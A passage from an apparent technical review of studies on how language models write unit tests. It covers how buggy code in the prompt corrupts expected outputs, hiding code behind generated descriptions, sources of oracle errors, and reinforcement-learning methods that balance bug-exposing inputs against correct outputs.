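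The severity of the bugs may explain part of the difference. Code from elsewhere came from a pool that included failed attempts by several small models, while a strong model's own failed attempts were probably closer to correct. A model that copies its expected outputs from a nearly correct program will get most of them right. Judging from the published drops, GPT-3.5's accuracy on MBPP was about 38% with incorrect code from elsewhere and 58% with its own incorrect code, while its accuracy with correct code barely changed. GPT-4's accuracy in the same study depended only slightly on how similar the incorrect program was to the correct one, which is evidence against this explanation, but textual similarity is a poor guide to how many inputs a program gets wrong.

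The finding is consistent with the July 2026 experiment, which compared seeing the code with not seeing it, because a model may be misled less by its own code than by someone else's and still do better when it sees neither. Their results also agree where the two studies overlap. In Huang and colleagues' data, tests written from the description alone caught the incorrect program in 81.3% of HumanEval tasks, 67.1% of MBPP tasks and 58.6% of APPS tasks. Adding that program to the prompt lowered these rates to 75.0%, 60.0% and 54.9%.

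The newer experiment also can't show whether it matters that a model wrote the code itself. If the one faulty program kept for each task was given to all five models, most of them were reading another model's code presented as their own. For a developer, the more useful result is that accuracy fell in both of Huang and colleagues' conditions, so the fact that a model wrote the code is not a reason to show it the code while it writes tests.

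### How likely the code must be to be right

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis kept only faulty programs, so they measured the harm of having a faulty program in the prompt but did not cover tests written after correct code. A correct program can help because the model can check its expected outputs against the code. A developer who doesn't know whether the code is right has to weigh this benefit against the harm from faulty code.

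Huang and colleagues' accuracies allow a rough estimate. Let *d* be the test-level accuracy with the description alone, *c* the accuracy with the description and correct code, and *w* the accuracy with the description and incorrect code. If the code is correct with probability *p*, showing it gives an expected accuracy of *pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*. This exceeds *d* when

*p* > (*d* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

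| | Description alone (*d*) | With correct code (*c*) | With incorrect code (*w*) | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 78.3% | 80.4% | 57.1% | 91% |
| MBPP | 71.9% | 75.4% | 46.3% | 88% |
| APPS | 67.1% | 66.0% | 37.9% | None |

For HumanEval, the threshold is (78.3 − 57.1) / (80.4 − 57.1) = 21.2 / 23.3, or about 0.91. It is high because correct code raises accuracy by only 2 points, while incorrect code lowers it by 21. On APPS, tests written from the description alone were more accurate than tests written with correct code, so showing the code never improved accuracy.

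These thresholds are calculated from averages for models released in 2023 and 2024. Huang and colleagues did not calculate them, and the thresholds may not hold for current models. They vary widely between the models in the study. For GPT-4, the break-even probability was between 48% and 58% on the three datasets, because correct code helped it more and incorrect code hurt it less. For GPT-4-turbo, it was between 78% and 84%.

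The APPS result depends partly on CodeLlama, whose tests from the description alone were 90.6% accurate but caught only 1.7% of the incorrect programs, which suggests that they checked very little. Without CodeLlama, the break-even on APPS is about 99%. If a developer needs the entire suite to be correct, the description alone is better on all three datasets, because its suite-level accuracy was higher than that of the description with correct code.

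Accuracy also gives equal weight to false alarms and missed bugs. If the code is correct, hiding it from the model causes some extra false alarms. If the code is wrong, showing it can lead to tests that miss the bug or fail when someone fixes it. A developer who cares more about missed bugs should require a higher probability that the code is correct than the table gives before showing it. But between a fifth and a third of the tests written from the description alone were still wrong, mostly because the model miscalculated an output.

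### Replacing the code with a description

In many projects, the code is the only record of what a program should do, so there is no original request to give to a fresh session. Zhao and colleagues tried to recover one by asking a model to write a documentation comment describing what a method was meant to do. They then asked for tests from that description, with the method's body removed from the prompt.

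The basic instruction asked for the method's purpose and warned that the code might be buggy. A longer version asked the model to first check the method for logical errors, judging by its name and surroundings, and for missing safeguards such as checks for empty values. The model then had to describe a corrected version. The table gives averages for the thirteen model configurations on the 318 buggy Defects4J methods.

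| In the prompt for tests | Misguided tests | Effective tests | Methods whose bug the tests found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 137.69 | 104.15 | 45.46 |
| Buggy code and the basic description | 146.08 | 121.92 | 51.85 |
| Buggy code and the instruction to analyse it | 174.31 | 137.77 | 53.77 |
| Neither code nor description | 64.38 | 95.38 | 55.46 |
| Basic description alone | 113.00 | 186.77 | 73.31 |
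| Description after analysis, alone | 87.38 | 230.23 | 87.15 |

When given the description written after analysis instead of the buggy code, the models wrote more than twice as many effective tests and over a third fewer misguided ones. Part of the rise in effective tests comes from longer suites, since the average configuration wrote about 4,550 tests from these descriptions and 3,540 from the code. As a share of all tests, effective tests still rose from 2.98% to 4.98%, and misguided tests fell from 3.84% to 1.91%.

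The models needed the description added and the code removed. Adding a description while leaving the code in place changed little, as in the experiments with short puzzles. Asking the model to look for bugs and write the tests in one go, with the code still in view, raised the number of misguided tests to 174. Removing the code without adding a description reduced misguided tests the most, but it also reduced effective ones, since the model had to guess what the method should do. Even so, the tests written with neither code nor description found bugs in ten more methods than the tests written from the buggy code.

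One of the methods builds the HTML for a tooltip on a web page. The buggy version inserted the tooltip's text without escaping it, that is, without converting characters that have a special meaning in HTML. According to the basic description, the text passed to the method should already be escaped, so escaping was the caller's job and the bug counted as correct behaviour. From this description, the model wrote three misguided tests and no effective ones. The longer instruction led to a description in which the method escapes the text itself, and from that the model wrote five effective tests and no misguided ones.

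### Descriptions that keep the bug

A description written from buggy code can carry the bug into the tests. To see how often this happened, two people separately labelled all 636 descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder-Plus wrote after analysis. They agreed on most and settled the rest by discussion. Zhao and colleagues chose these models because the method had reduced the number of misguided suites most for Gemini and least for Qwen.

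| | Gemini 2.5 Pro: methods | Misguided | Bug found | Qwen3-Coder-Plus: methods | Misguided | Bug found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description gives the corrected behaviour | 198 | 13 | 80 | 151 | 11 | 55 |
| Description keeps the bug | 48 | 24 | 6 | 66 | 23 | 14 |
| Description does neither | 72 | 6 | 14 | 101 | 6 | 17 |

The "misguided" columns count methods with at least one misguided test. The bug survived in 15% of Gemini's descriptions and 21% of Qwen's. In those cases, Gemini wrote a misguided test for half of the methods and Qwen for about a third. For the other methods, the share was about 7% for both models.

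Even when the description gave the corrected behaviour, the tests found the bug in only 40% of methods for Gemini and 36% for Qwen. In the other cases, the model presumably chose inputs that did not reach the bug, wrote tests that did not compile or got the expected output wrong.

The analysis step also increased the share of fail-both tests, which fail on both versions of the program. These made up 18.15% of the tests written from the descriptions produced after analysis, compared with 16.19% of those from the basic descriptions and 16.36% of those from the code. A model that looks for mistakes can invent some and then write tests for behaviour that neither version has.

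The method probably works better on Defects4J than on private code, where a model can't use its memory of a public library to correct a description. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also lack the knowledge to infer what highly specialised code is meant to do.

### Three rounds of refinement

Zhao and colleagues also had the model revise its tests in response to error messages for three rounds, once with the buggy code in the prompt and once with a description instead. The number of tests that compiled grew at a similar rate in both cases, but the revisions added different kinds of tests in each.

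| Average change after three rounds | With the buggy code | With a description |
|---|---|---|
| Misguided tests | +31.77 | +18.08 |
| Effective tests | +17.62 | +35.69 |
| Methods with a misguided test | +8.62 | +3.38 |
| Methods whose bug the tests found | +5.69 | +9.85 |

When the model could see the buggy code, the refinement loop added almost two misguided tests for every effective one. The initial ratio was about 1.3 to 1, so refinement increased the proportion of misguided tests. With a description, the loop added about two effective tests for every misguided one. Some of the growth in both counts must come from tests that did not compile at first and ran after a repair. The experiment does not show how many misguided tests were effective before the model changed their assertions.

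### The cost on correct code

A developer who doesn't know whether a method has a bug would have to use descriptions for correct code too. Zhao and colleagues tested this by applying their approach to the fixed versions. The average share of tests that failed on the correct code rose only from 37.45% to 39.04%, and line coverage rose from 71.49% to 75.10%. These models are much newer than the ones behind the break-even estimate, and hiding correct code from them did little harm on average.

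The effect of removing the correct code varied by model. The share of failing tests rose from 30.55% to 38.69% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 31.89% to 40.57% for Grok-4, but fell from 42.71% to 35.98% for Qwen3-Coder-Plus. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 had been among the best at writing correct tests from correct code, so removing it could worsen their results more.

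## Wrong expected outputs in tests written from the specification

Hiding the code from a model stops it from copying a bug, but the model then has to work out every expected output from the specification. To write `median([7,1,4,10,3,8]) == 5.5`, for example, it must sort the list, notice that its length is even, find the two middle values and average them. A model that reasons first can write down these steps and check them, while one that writes the test straight away has to produce 5.5 without written steps to check, though the finished assertion looks the same in both cases.

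### Where the wrong values come from

Some wrong expected values come from calculation errors. The list [12,5,9,31,4,17,22,8] sorts to 4, 5, 8, 9, 12, 17, 22, 31, so its median is (9 + 12) / 2 = 10.5. If the model drops the 5 while sorting, seven numbers remain and the middle one is 12. It then writes `== 12`, which looks as plausible as the right answer.

A model can also calculate correctly from a rule it has misread. The Unix scheduler cron reads `*/2` in its day-of-week field as every second day counted from Sunday, which gives Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. The count restarts each week, so a job runs on 8 days in a fortnight that starts on a Sunday. A model that takes `*/2` to mean "every two days" would expect 7. The example is based on *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which reports that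 a command in cronie, one version of cron, wrongly listed a run on a Monday.

A shortcut that usually works can fail at a boundary. Suppose a function must choose the smaller Java type, `int` or `long`, that can hold a positive hexadecimal number. An `int` has 32 bits, and eight hexadecimal digits also make 32 bits, so a model might give `int` as the expected output for `80000000`. But one bit of an `int` holds the sign, so the largest `int` is 2,147,483,647. `80000000` is 2,147,483,648 in decimal, so the right answer is `long`.

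Sometimes the specification allows several answers. If it asks only for "the middle value", the result for [1,2,3,4] could be 2, 3 or 2.5, and Python's standard library has a function for each (`median_low`, `median_high` and `median`).

A test may also use an input that the specification does not cover. An empty list has no median, so no number would be correct in place of the 0 in `median([]) == 0`. The corrected program raises an `IndexError`, and the test fails just as it would with a wrong expected value.

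Comparing several attempts by a model should expose many slips, since the model is unlikely to make the same slip twice. It should help less with misreadings and not at all with an empty list.

### What older models achieved from a description alone

In the study by Huang and colleagues, models from 2023 and 2024 wrote tests from a description alone. The table gives the accuracy of those tests.

| | Test-level accuracy | Suite-level accuracy |
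|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 78.3% | 52.3% |
| MBPP | 71.9% | 56.8% |
| APPS | 67.1% | 36.2% |

Nearly half of the suites on HumanEval and nearly two-thirds on APPS contained at least one wrong test. Stronger models also produced suites with wrong tests. GPT-4-turbo's tests on HumanEval were 87.2% accurate, but only 49.4% of its suites were fully correct.

High accuracy could also mean that a model tested very little. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest test-level accuracy on HumanEval, at 91.6%, yet its tests caught the incorrect program in only 25.9% of tasks. GPT-4-turbo's less accurate tests caught it in 95.3%.

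Huang and colleagues found that 99.3% of the incorrect HumanEval tests GPT-4 wrote from the description alone had a wrong oracle, and 0.7% had an invalid input. Since 82.3% of GPT-4's tests were correct, roughly one test in six had a wrong oracle and about one in 800 an invalid input.

That split comes from one model and one dataset, and HumanEval's short descriptions make it easy to see which inputs are allowed. *CodeContests+* (2025), which describes a system for building tests for competitive programming problems, notes that these problems usually put constraints on the input, such as a maximum size. *AutoCode* (2025), a similar system, includes a *validator*, a program that checks each input against the constraints so that an invalid one doesn't cause the tests to reject a correct solution. Invalid inputs are probably much more common for competitive programming problems than 0.7%.

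Huang and colleagues also tested one GPT-3.5 model on C++ and Java versions of HumanEval. When it wrote tests from the description alone, 29.6% of its C++ suites and 76.0% of its Java suites were fully correct. The right output for a given input hardly depends on the programming language, so most of this gap must have another cause, such as tests that do not compile. Some of the errors in the Python figures may also have causes other than the model getting the output wrong.

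### How well models predict outputs

The closest measure of how well models work out expected outputs is a task in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, that gives a model a problem statement and an input and asks for the output. *DuET* (2026) describes a method that combines running code the model has written with having the model step through pseudocode. It reports that GPT-4-Turbo from April 2024 got 81.1% of outputs right on the first answer with this method, 5.6 percentage points more than with TestChain, an earlier method.

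The evaluation used an old model because the problems date from May 2023 to April 2024, and newer models' training data may include them, which would make their scores hard to interpret. The 81.1% is therefore weak evidence of what a current reasoning model could do on unfamiliar problems.

Most recent measurements use a related task, in which the model is given a program and an input and predicts what the program returns. The program spells out every step, so the model can't go wrong by misreading a description. But the task can be harder than working from a specification, because a program may take hundreds of steps to reach a result that a reader of the specification could see at once.

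*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested models on 400 cases. The strongest setting correctly predicted 93.0% of final outputs on shorter inputs and 77.0% on longer ones, but less than 66% of program states partway through a run. Models did much better with reasoning turned on. The lower accuracy on intermediate states suggests that a model can sometimes predict the right output without following every step, although state questions may also be harder because they ask for more detail.

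Models score even lower on real code. *CodeSense* (2025) found that its best open model of 14 billion parameters scored 75% on *CRUXEval*, a widely used set of short programs, but 37% on code from real projects. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) found that average success at predicting outputs fell from 72.29% on less complex problems to 36.13% on more complex ones. Some of the models ran with reasoning disabled or set to low effort, so these averages understate what the strongest settings could do.

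Near-perfect scores on the older benchmarks can also mislead. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) reports that models score almost perfectly on the original CRUXEval-style examples but much lower when researchers keep the programs and change the inputs. The models may have memorised some of the original examples, or the altered inputs may be more unusual. Both explanations matter for testing because test writers look for inputs that nobody has tried.

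A model can check its own expected outputs, but these checks are weakest at catching wrong ones. *Coding Triangle* (2025) asked models whether test cases were correct. The best model, QwQ-32B, accepted up to 90% of the official test cases, all of which were correct. A model that accepted everything would have scored 100%, so this figure doesn't show how well QwQ-32B detects wrong test cases. When models judged test cases they had written, most of their mistakes were accepting wrong ones.

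### Oracles from business requirements

Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tested how well models write tests from the kind of description a customer or manager might write. They compared the buggy and fixed code for ten bugs from Commons Lang, a Java library in Defects4J, and wrote a plain-language requirement for each bug, deliberately leaving in some of the vagueness of real requirements. Five models received each requirement and the names and types their code needed to compile, but no source code or examples.

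Each model wrote a program that computes the expected result for any input, rather than a single expected value. The program does the arithmetic, so the model can't make arithmetic mistakes, but the model still has to get the rule right. The researchers ran these programs on test cases they had written and compared the results with those of an oracle they had written by hand from the requirement and with those of the Defects4J implementation.

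| Model | Agrees with the handwritten oracle | Agrees with the implementation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.9% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.0% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 3n | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 64.4% |

The figures for Mistral 7B cover nine bugs because the researchers excluded oracles that did not compile. Counting those as failures would have lowered its score.

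The averages hide large differences between bugs. Every model scored perfectly on a bug about looking up a calendar by time zone, but F1 scores ranged from only 0.20 to 0.55 on one that required choosing a number type by counting decimal digits. Scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.92 on a similar rule for hexadecimal digits, which is close to the `int` and `long` example above. Ma and Eisty suggest that models handle behaviour well when it resembles common programming idioms and struggle with multi-step numerical reasoning.

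ChatGPT 5.1 also rated how technical and how ambiguous each requirement was, but the ratings had no reliable relationship with accuracy. For example, every model got the time-zone requirement right, although its ambiguity rating was 4 out of 5. A requirement about preserving whitespace had the lowest possible ambiguity rating, 1, but still gave F1 scores as low as 0.40.

But Ma and Eisty call their study a pilot, and its ten bugs are too few to rule out a relationship. Correlations with how technical a requirement was ranged from −0.50 to 0.24, depending on the model and the standard. With ten data points, even a correlation of −0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.86 to 0.19. The ratings came from a single model, and they may not measure the kind of ambiguity that leads to a wrong expected output.

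### Correct inputs and explicit specifications

A test might miss a fault because its input does not reach the faulty code. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility in one experiment in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write 233,300 programs for tasks from four Python benchmarks, using both the original and deliberately defective descriptions. They compared each program's outputs with the reference solution's. They then dropped the easy faults and kept only the hardest one per task for each model, which left 6,066 faulty programs.

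Models then wrote tests, and the researchers selected suites from them that reached high coverage or high mutation scores. These suites often triggered the faults but rarely detected them. The researchers then took the tests that triggered a fault, removed the assertions and asked a model to write new ones from the input and the task description, without showing it the faulty code. The table shows the published results for the suites selected by mutation score, averaged over the five models.

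| | Faults triggered | Detected, original assertions | Detected, new assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 16.7% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| MBPP | 27.2% | 0.8% | 11.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 46.7% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| NaturalCodeBench | 38.6% | 3.1% | 8.2% |

The highest fault detection rate was 28.6%, for GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench, up from 1.0% with the original assertions. Hamidi and colleagues report that the models detected at most about 30% of faults, even with inputs that trigger the faults and an explicit specification.

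That ceiling is a share of all faults, including those that no test in the suite triggered. GPT-5-mini's suites on BigCodeBench triggered 77.4% of the faults, and its new assertions caught about 37% of those. Across the averages in the table, the share of triggered faults caught ranges from about a fifth to two-fifths.

It is less clear how much of this shortfall comes from wrong expected outputs. Hamidi and colleagues define a test as detecting a fault if its input triggers the fault and its oracle rejects the faulty output. A fail-both test meets that definition, since it rejects the faulty output as well as the correct one. If the researchers applied the definition literally, a calculation error would usually count as a success, and the missed faults would have to come from loose assertions or from expected values that happen to match the faulty program, perhaps because a model misread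 the task the same way both times. If they also required the test to pass on the reference solution, calculation errors could explain much of the shortfall.

The detection rates for suites drawn by branch or statement coverage stayed the same to three decimal places after the researchers replaced the assertions, which is hard to explain. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to the unchanged inputs, but detection depends on the assertions, which were new. Either the new assertions were not added to those suites or the table has an error, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

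Results were better on the real bugs that Bodicoat and colleagues used. When the models had a developer's test input and no code, only about half of the tests compiled, but about 86% of those passed on the fixed program. The pass rate was 74% when the prompt included the buggy method and 76% when it included the buggy class. The tests that compiled without code in the prompt may have been the easier ones.

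### Documentation and a frontier model

The models in these experiments are mostly small or at least a year old. Naziri and colleagues give evidence about a frontier model, Claude Opus 5, though for a different kind of test. A *property-based test* checks a rule on many generated inputs, for example that a sorting function's output is always in order. To write one, the model has to know what the program is supposed to do, but it doesn't have to calculate each output.

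The study compared two tools on ten programs, including PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC. Proptest-AI gives the model only a feature's documentation and, where needed, a description of how to run the program. Agentic-PBT lets the model read the code, run its tests and revise those it judges to be false alarms. For each tool, two of the researchers independently classified 30 failures drawn at random. Four of the 30 failures from Proptest-AI were real violations, compared with nine of the 30 from Agentic-PBT. The rest included wrong expectations and expectations about behaviour that the documentation leaves open. With samples this small, the difference could be due to chance.

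The share of tests that are wrong can be much smaller than the share of failures that are false alarms. Proptest-AI's 6,853 tests produced 1,298 distinct failures, of which about 1,125 would be false alarms at the sampled rate. Even if each false alarm came from a different test, only about 16% of the tests would be involved.

With filtering, the same model found many real bugs. After an AI agent discarded likely false alarms and the researchers read the remaining candidates, they reported 180 bugs that Agentic-PBT found. When they wrote the paper, the programs' maintainers had confirmed 109 and rejected 3. Of the 180, 156 were wrong results rather than crashes, so finding them depended on the oracle. For the cron example, the model wrote a 92-line Python version of the manual's rules and compared its answers with the program's. This avoids calculating by hand, but the Python version would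 repeat any misreading of the manual.

### When the specification or the reference is at fault

A wrong expected output is the specification's fault if a careful reader could follow the specification exactly and still arrive at that output. For example, when a model expects 3 for [1,2,3,4], the specification is at fault if it asks for "the middle value", but not if it requires the average of the two middle values.

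Most studies can't make this distinction, because they compare each test with a single reference solution. Suppose a function must return two numbers from a list that add up to a target. For the list [1,2,3,4] and the target 5, both (1, 4) and (2, 3) are right. If the reference solution returns (1, 4), a study will count a test that expects (2, 3) as an oracle error. Yet a test that expects (1, 4) is just as strict, because it would reject a program that returns (2, 3). Both tests should instead check that the two numbers are in the list and add up to 5.

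A test can fail on a correct program even when its expected value is mathematically right. The median of 0.1 and 0.2 is 0.15, but the corrected `median` returns 0.15000000000000002 because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. The test `median([0.1,0.2]) == 0.15` therefore fails.

A reference solution can also contain bugs, which Hamidi and colleagues acknowledge would make them misclassify programs. They say they reduced this risk by adding more tests. But those tests compare programs with the same reference solution, so they can expose more differences but cannot show whether the program or the reference is wrong.

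Ma and Eisty's handwritten oracle matched the implementation in 95.8% of test cases on average, and they accept that the oracle is one interpretation among several. The paper does not make clear whether the implementation was the buggy or the fixed version. The bug caused some of the mismatches if it was the buggy version, but if it was the fixed one, they show that either the requirement or the oracle had missed something.

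The error rates in these studies include an unknown share of legitimate alternatives, because none of the studies counted them. That share is probably small for short puzzles that ask for a single number or string, and larger for tasks like those in BigCodeBench, where the output may be a file or a chart.

Systems that build tests for competitive programming deal with the problem more directly. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) describes a system in which a model writes a program to generate inputs, and known correct solutions produce the expected outputs. The system flags any input on which two correct solutions give different outputs. The disagreement can mean that the input breaks the problem's constraints or that the problem allows several answers. Discarding the input is safe in either case, but it would also remove good inputs from problems with many valid answers. For those problems, AutoCode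 includes a *checker*, a program that decides whether an output satisfies the rules instead of comparing it with one stored answer.

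## Harder inputs and less accurate expected outputs

A correct test, such as `median([3,1,2]) == 2`, can still miss a bug. To find one, a model has to choose an input on which the program fails and work out the correct output for it. The inputs that expose bugs are often those whose correct outputs are hardest to work out.

Suppose a version of `median` has its own sorting routine that makes mistakes on lists of more than 16 numbers. To expose the bug, the model has to write out at least 17 numbers, sort them without dropping one and find the middle. Other bugs appear only at the largest value that the specification allows, or when two unusual conditions occur together. Long inputs add steps to the calculation, and extreme ones lie at the boundaries where shortcuts fail. A model that looks for difficult inputs should therefore find more bugs but write more wrong expected outputs than one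 that sticks to simple inputs.

### Attack rate, output accuracy and the joint rate

Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off with three rates in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*. Each task in a dataset *D* has a description, a faulty program *b* and a reference solution *r*. For each task, a model writes one test with an input *x* and an expected output *y*. In the formulas, 1[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all tasks.

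attack rate = (100 / |*D*|) · Σ 1[*r*(*x*) ≠ *b*(*x*)]

output accuracy = (100 / |*D*|) · Σ 1[*y* = *r*(*x*)]

joint rate = (100 / |*D*|) · Σ 1[*r*(*x*) ≠ *b*(*x*) and *y* = *r*(*x*)]

The attack rate does not depend on the expected output, so the fail-both test `median([7,1,4,10,3,8]) == 6` counts as a successful attack. Output accuracy does not depend on the faulty program. The joint rate is the share of effective tests. For the four `median` tests, the attack rate is 75%, output accuracy is 50% and the joint rate is 25%.

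Suppose a model writes 200 tests, half with easy inputs and half with hard ones. Multiplying the first two rates would give 37.5%, which is wrong because the product equals the joint rate only if the model's expected outputs are as accurate for inputs that expose the bug as for those that don't.

| Inputs | Tests | Expose the bug | Correct output | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 10 | 90 | 9 |
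| Hard | 100 | 70 | 30 | 21 |
| All | 200 | 80 (40%) | 120 (60%) | 30 (15%) |

Within each group, multiplying the attack rate by output accuracy gives the right number of effective tests, since 10% of 90 is 9 and 70% of 30 is 21. Across all 200 tests, the product is 24%, but only 15% of the tests are effective, because most of the inputs that expose the bug are hard. From the overall attack rate of 40% and output accuracy of 60% alone, one can conclude only that between 0 and 40% of the tests are effective.

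Hard inputs are still better in this example, producing 21 effective tests against 9 for easy inputs. If the model got only 10% of the expected outputs right for hard inputs, those inputs would produce 7 effective tests, and easy inputs would be better.

Dividing the joint rate by the attack rate gives the model's accuracy on the inputs that expose the bug. Here it is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%, compared with 75% on the other inputs.

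### Training on tests that expose a bug

Prasad and colleagues trained models with a method called UTGen. They took about 48,300 Python problems with solutions from Tülu 3, a public collection of training examples, and assumed the solutions were correct. The model to be trained wrote two corrupted versions of each solution, then had five attempts per version to find an input on which the corrupted version and the original gave different outputs. The expected output came from running the original solution, so it did not depend on the model's arithmetic.

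The model then received the finished test and explained why the expected output was right. Each training prompt contains the problem and the faulty program, and the answer contains the test, with the explanation before the expected output. This produced roughly 30,000 examples for each model with 7 or 8 billion parameters and nearly 70,000 for one with 32 billion. An explanation written for a known answer might not help the model find the answer unaided.

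The researchers evaluated the models on three sets of faulty programs. HE+Fix has 158 programs that fail every test because of errors people introduced. MBPP+Fix has 325 failed attempts by small language models. MBPP+Fix (Hard) has 170 failed attempts that pass between 50% and 95% of the tests, so their bugs are subtle.

The table gives results on the hard set for three ways of writing tests. In "Random", the model saw only the description and wrote any valid test. In "Prompted", the model also saw the faulty program, was told that the program was incorrect, and had to write a test that broke it. "Trained" used the same prompt after UTGen training. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

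| Model | Method | Attack rate | Output accuracy | Joint rate | Accuracy on inputs that expose the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 21.76% | 39.80% | 9.02% | 41% |
| | Prompted | 40.59% | 26.86% | 9.61% | 24% |
| | Trained | 41.37% | 47.75% | 16.67% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Random | 26.27% | 57.25% | 13.53% | 52% |
| | Prompted | 39.80% | 40.78% | 14.71% | 37% |
| | Trained | 41.96% | 58.04% | 20.20% | 48% |
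| Qwen2.5 32B | Random | 25.29% | 47.25% | 11.37% | 45% |
| | Prompted | 51.96% | 48.43% | 29.41% | 57% |
| | Trained | 56.08% | 59.22% | 34.71% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | Random | 23.92% | 57.25% | 17.25% | 72% |
| | Prompted | 54.51% | 60.39% | 33.33% | 61% |

When the smaller models wrote harder inputs, their expected outputs became less accurate. Asking Llama 3.1 to break the program nearly doubled its attack rate but lowered its output accuracy by 13 points, so the joint rate barely changed. The two larger models doubled their attack rates without losing accuracy overall, but this may not hold in general, since prompting lowered the 32B model's accuracy from 50.17% to 35.59% on MBPP+Fix.

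Training mostly improved the expected outputs. Compared with the prompted version, the trained Qwen2.5 7B gained 17 points in output accuracy but only 2 in attack rate. The joint rate rose by 5.5 points, so about two-thirds of the additional correct outputs were for inputs that did not expose the bug. Tests from trained models were also better feedback for debugging.

On HE+Fix, where almost any input exposes the bug, the random method had the highest joint rate for all four open models. For Qwen2.5 7B, its rate was 86.47%, compared with 53.91% for prompting and 72.48% after training. Looking for difficult inputs made the expected outputs less accurate and exposed almost no additional bugs.

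### Harder inputs or misleading code

Prasad and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to harder inputs. But the prompted models also saw the faulty program, unlike the random baseline, and faulty code can lead a model to the wrong expected output. On HE+Fix, prompting raised Qwen2.5 7B's attack rate by only 2 points and lowered its accuracy by 33 points. The prompt warned that the program was incorrect, but the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the code from the effect of harder inputs.

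The random tests offer a rough check, because the models wrote them without seeing the code. If inputs that expose bugs were always harder to answer, the models should be less accurate on them than on other inputs. On the hard set, three of the six models that Prasad and colleagues tested were less accurate on the inputs that exposed the bug, and the other three, including GPT-4o, were more accurate. The check is weak, since random inputs are mostly simple and there are only 170 problems, but it suggests that difficulty is not the only cause.

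### Rewarding correct outputs and successful attacks

*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) replaced fixed training examples with reinforcement learning. Its terms differ from UTGen's. Its "attack rate" is the joint rate, and its "input attack rate" is the attack rate as defined above.

For each test, the model can earn three equally weighted rewards. It earns one for the right answer format, one if the expected output matches the reference solution, and an attack reward if the faulty program also fails the test. The attack reward requires a correct expected output, so an input that exposes the bug doesn't earn it if the expected output is wrong. A correct test that misses the bug still earns part of the total reward.

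Li and colleagues also tried other rewards, using the same training method and the same kind of prompt.

| Reward | Attack rate | Output accuracy | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output, plus any input that exposes the bug | 62.56% | 44.67% | 30.07% |
| Only tests that do both | 47.53% | 67.72% | 29.74% |
| ATGen's three parts | 47.09% | 65.64% | 30.29% |

Rewarding inputs for exposing the bug, whether or not the expected output was correct, raised the attack rate by 15 points but lowered accuracy by about 20. The joint rate stayed at about 30% under all three rewards, so the choice of reward changed the balance between attack rate and accuracy without producing more effective tests.

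To get past this limit, Li and colleagues made the bugs harder as the model improved. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, writes many solutions to the same problem, and the system looks for one that is wrong but passes the test the generator just wrote. This program becomes the next target. In the *adaptive* version, the system looks for a replacement only if the generator has exposed the bug in the current program.

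Li and colleagues evaluated the generators on 911 faulty programs for problems from APPS and Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The hard bugs are the one-third that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct found least often.

| | Output accuracy, all bugs | Joint rate, all bugs | Output accuracy, hard bugs | Joint rate, hard bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.56% | 14.37% | 27.96% | 7.56% |
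| GPT-4-turbo | 41.16% | 23.38% | 47.03% | 20.06% |
| UTGen 7B | 31.83% | 16.24% | 34.21% | 8.55% |
| ATGen 7B, fixed bugs | 71.56% | 34.02% | 69.40% | 18.42% |
| ATGen 7B, adaptive | 74.42% | 36.99% | 67.43% | 21.05% |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself, which raised the joint rate from 14.37% to 34.02%. The harder bugs added 3 points, or about 27 of the 911 programs. On the hard bugs, ATGen's outputs were 20 points more accurate than GPT-4-turbo's, but its joint rate was only 1 point higher, because most of the extra accuracy was on tests that missed the bug. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ATGen, which started from the model used to define which bugs were hard.

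A longer search for harder programs had the same mixed effect. When Li and colleagues raised the limit from 10 search attempts to 30, the attack rate rose from 47.96% to 49.94% and output accuracy fell from 74.09% to 70.69%.

### Correct outputs first, then counterexamples

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* describes a method called Test Cases Scaling (TCS), which changes the reward during training. In the first stage, a test earns 1 if the reference solution returns the expected output and the test does not copy an example from the problem statement. In the second stage, the test must also fail on a particular wrong program that a model wrote recently. A test that misses the bug earns 0 even if its expected output is correct.

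Training switches to the second reward when about 75% of the model's expected outputs are correct. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached this point after 200 training steps, and one with 7 billion after 40. When the smaller model trained with the second reward from the start, its rewards stayed near zero for long periods because it could rarely satisfy both conditions at once. ATGen's variant that rewarded only tests that met both conditions worked without a first stage, so whether a first stage is needed may depend on how well the model initially writes tests.

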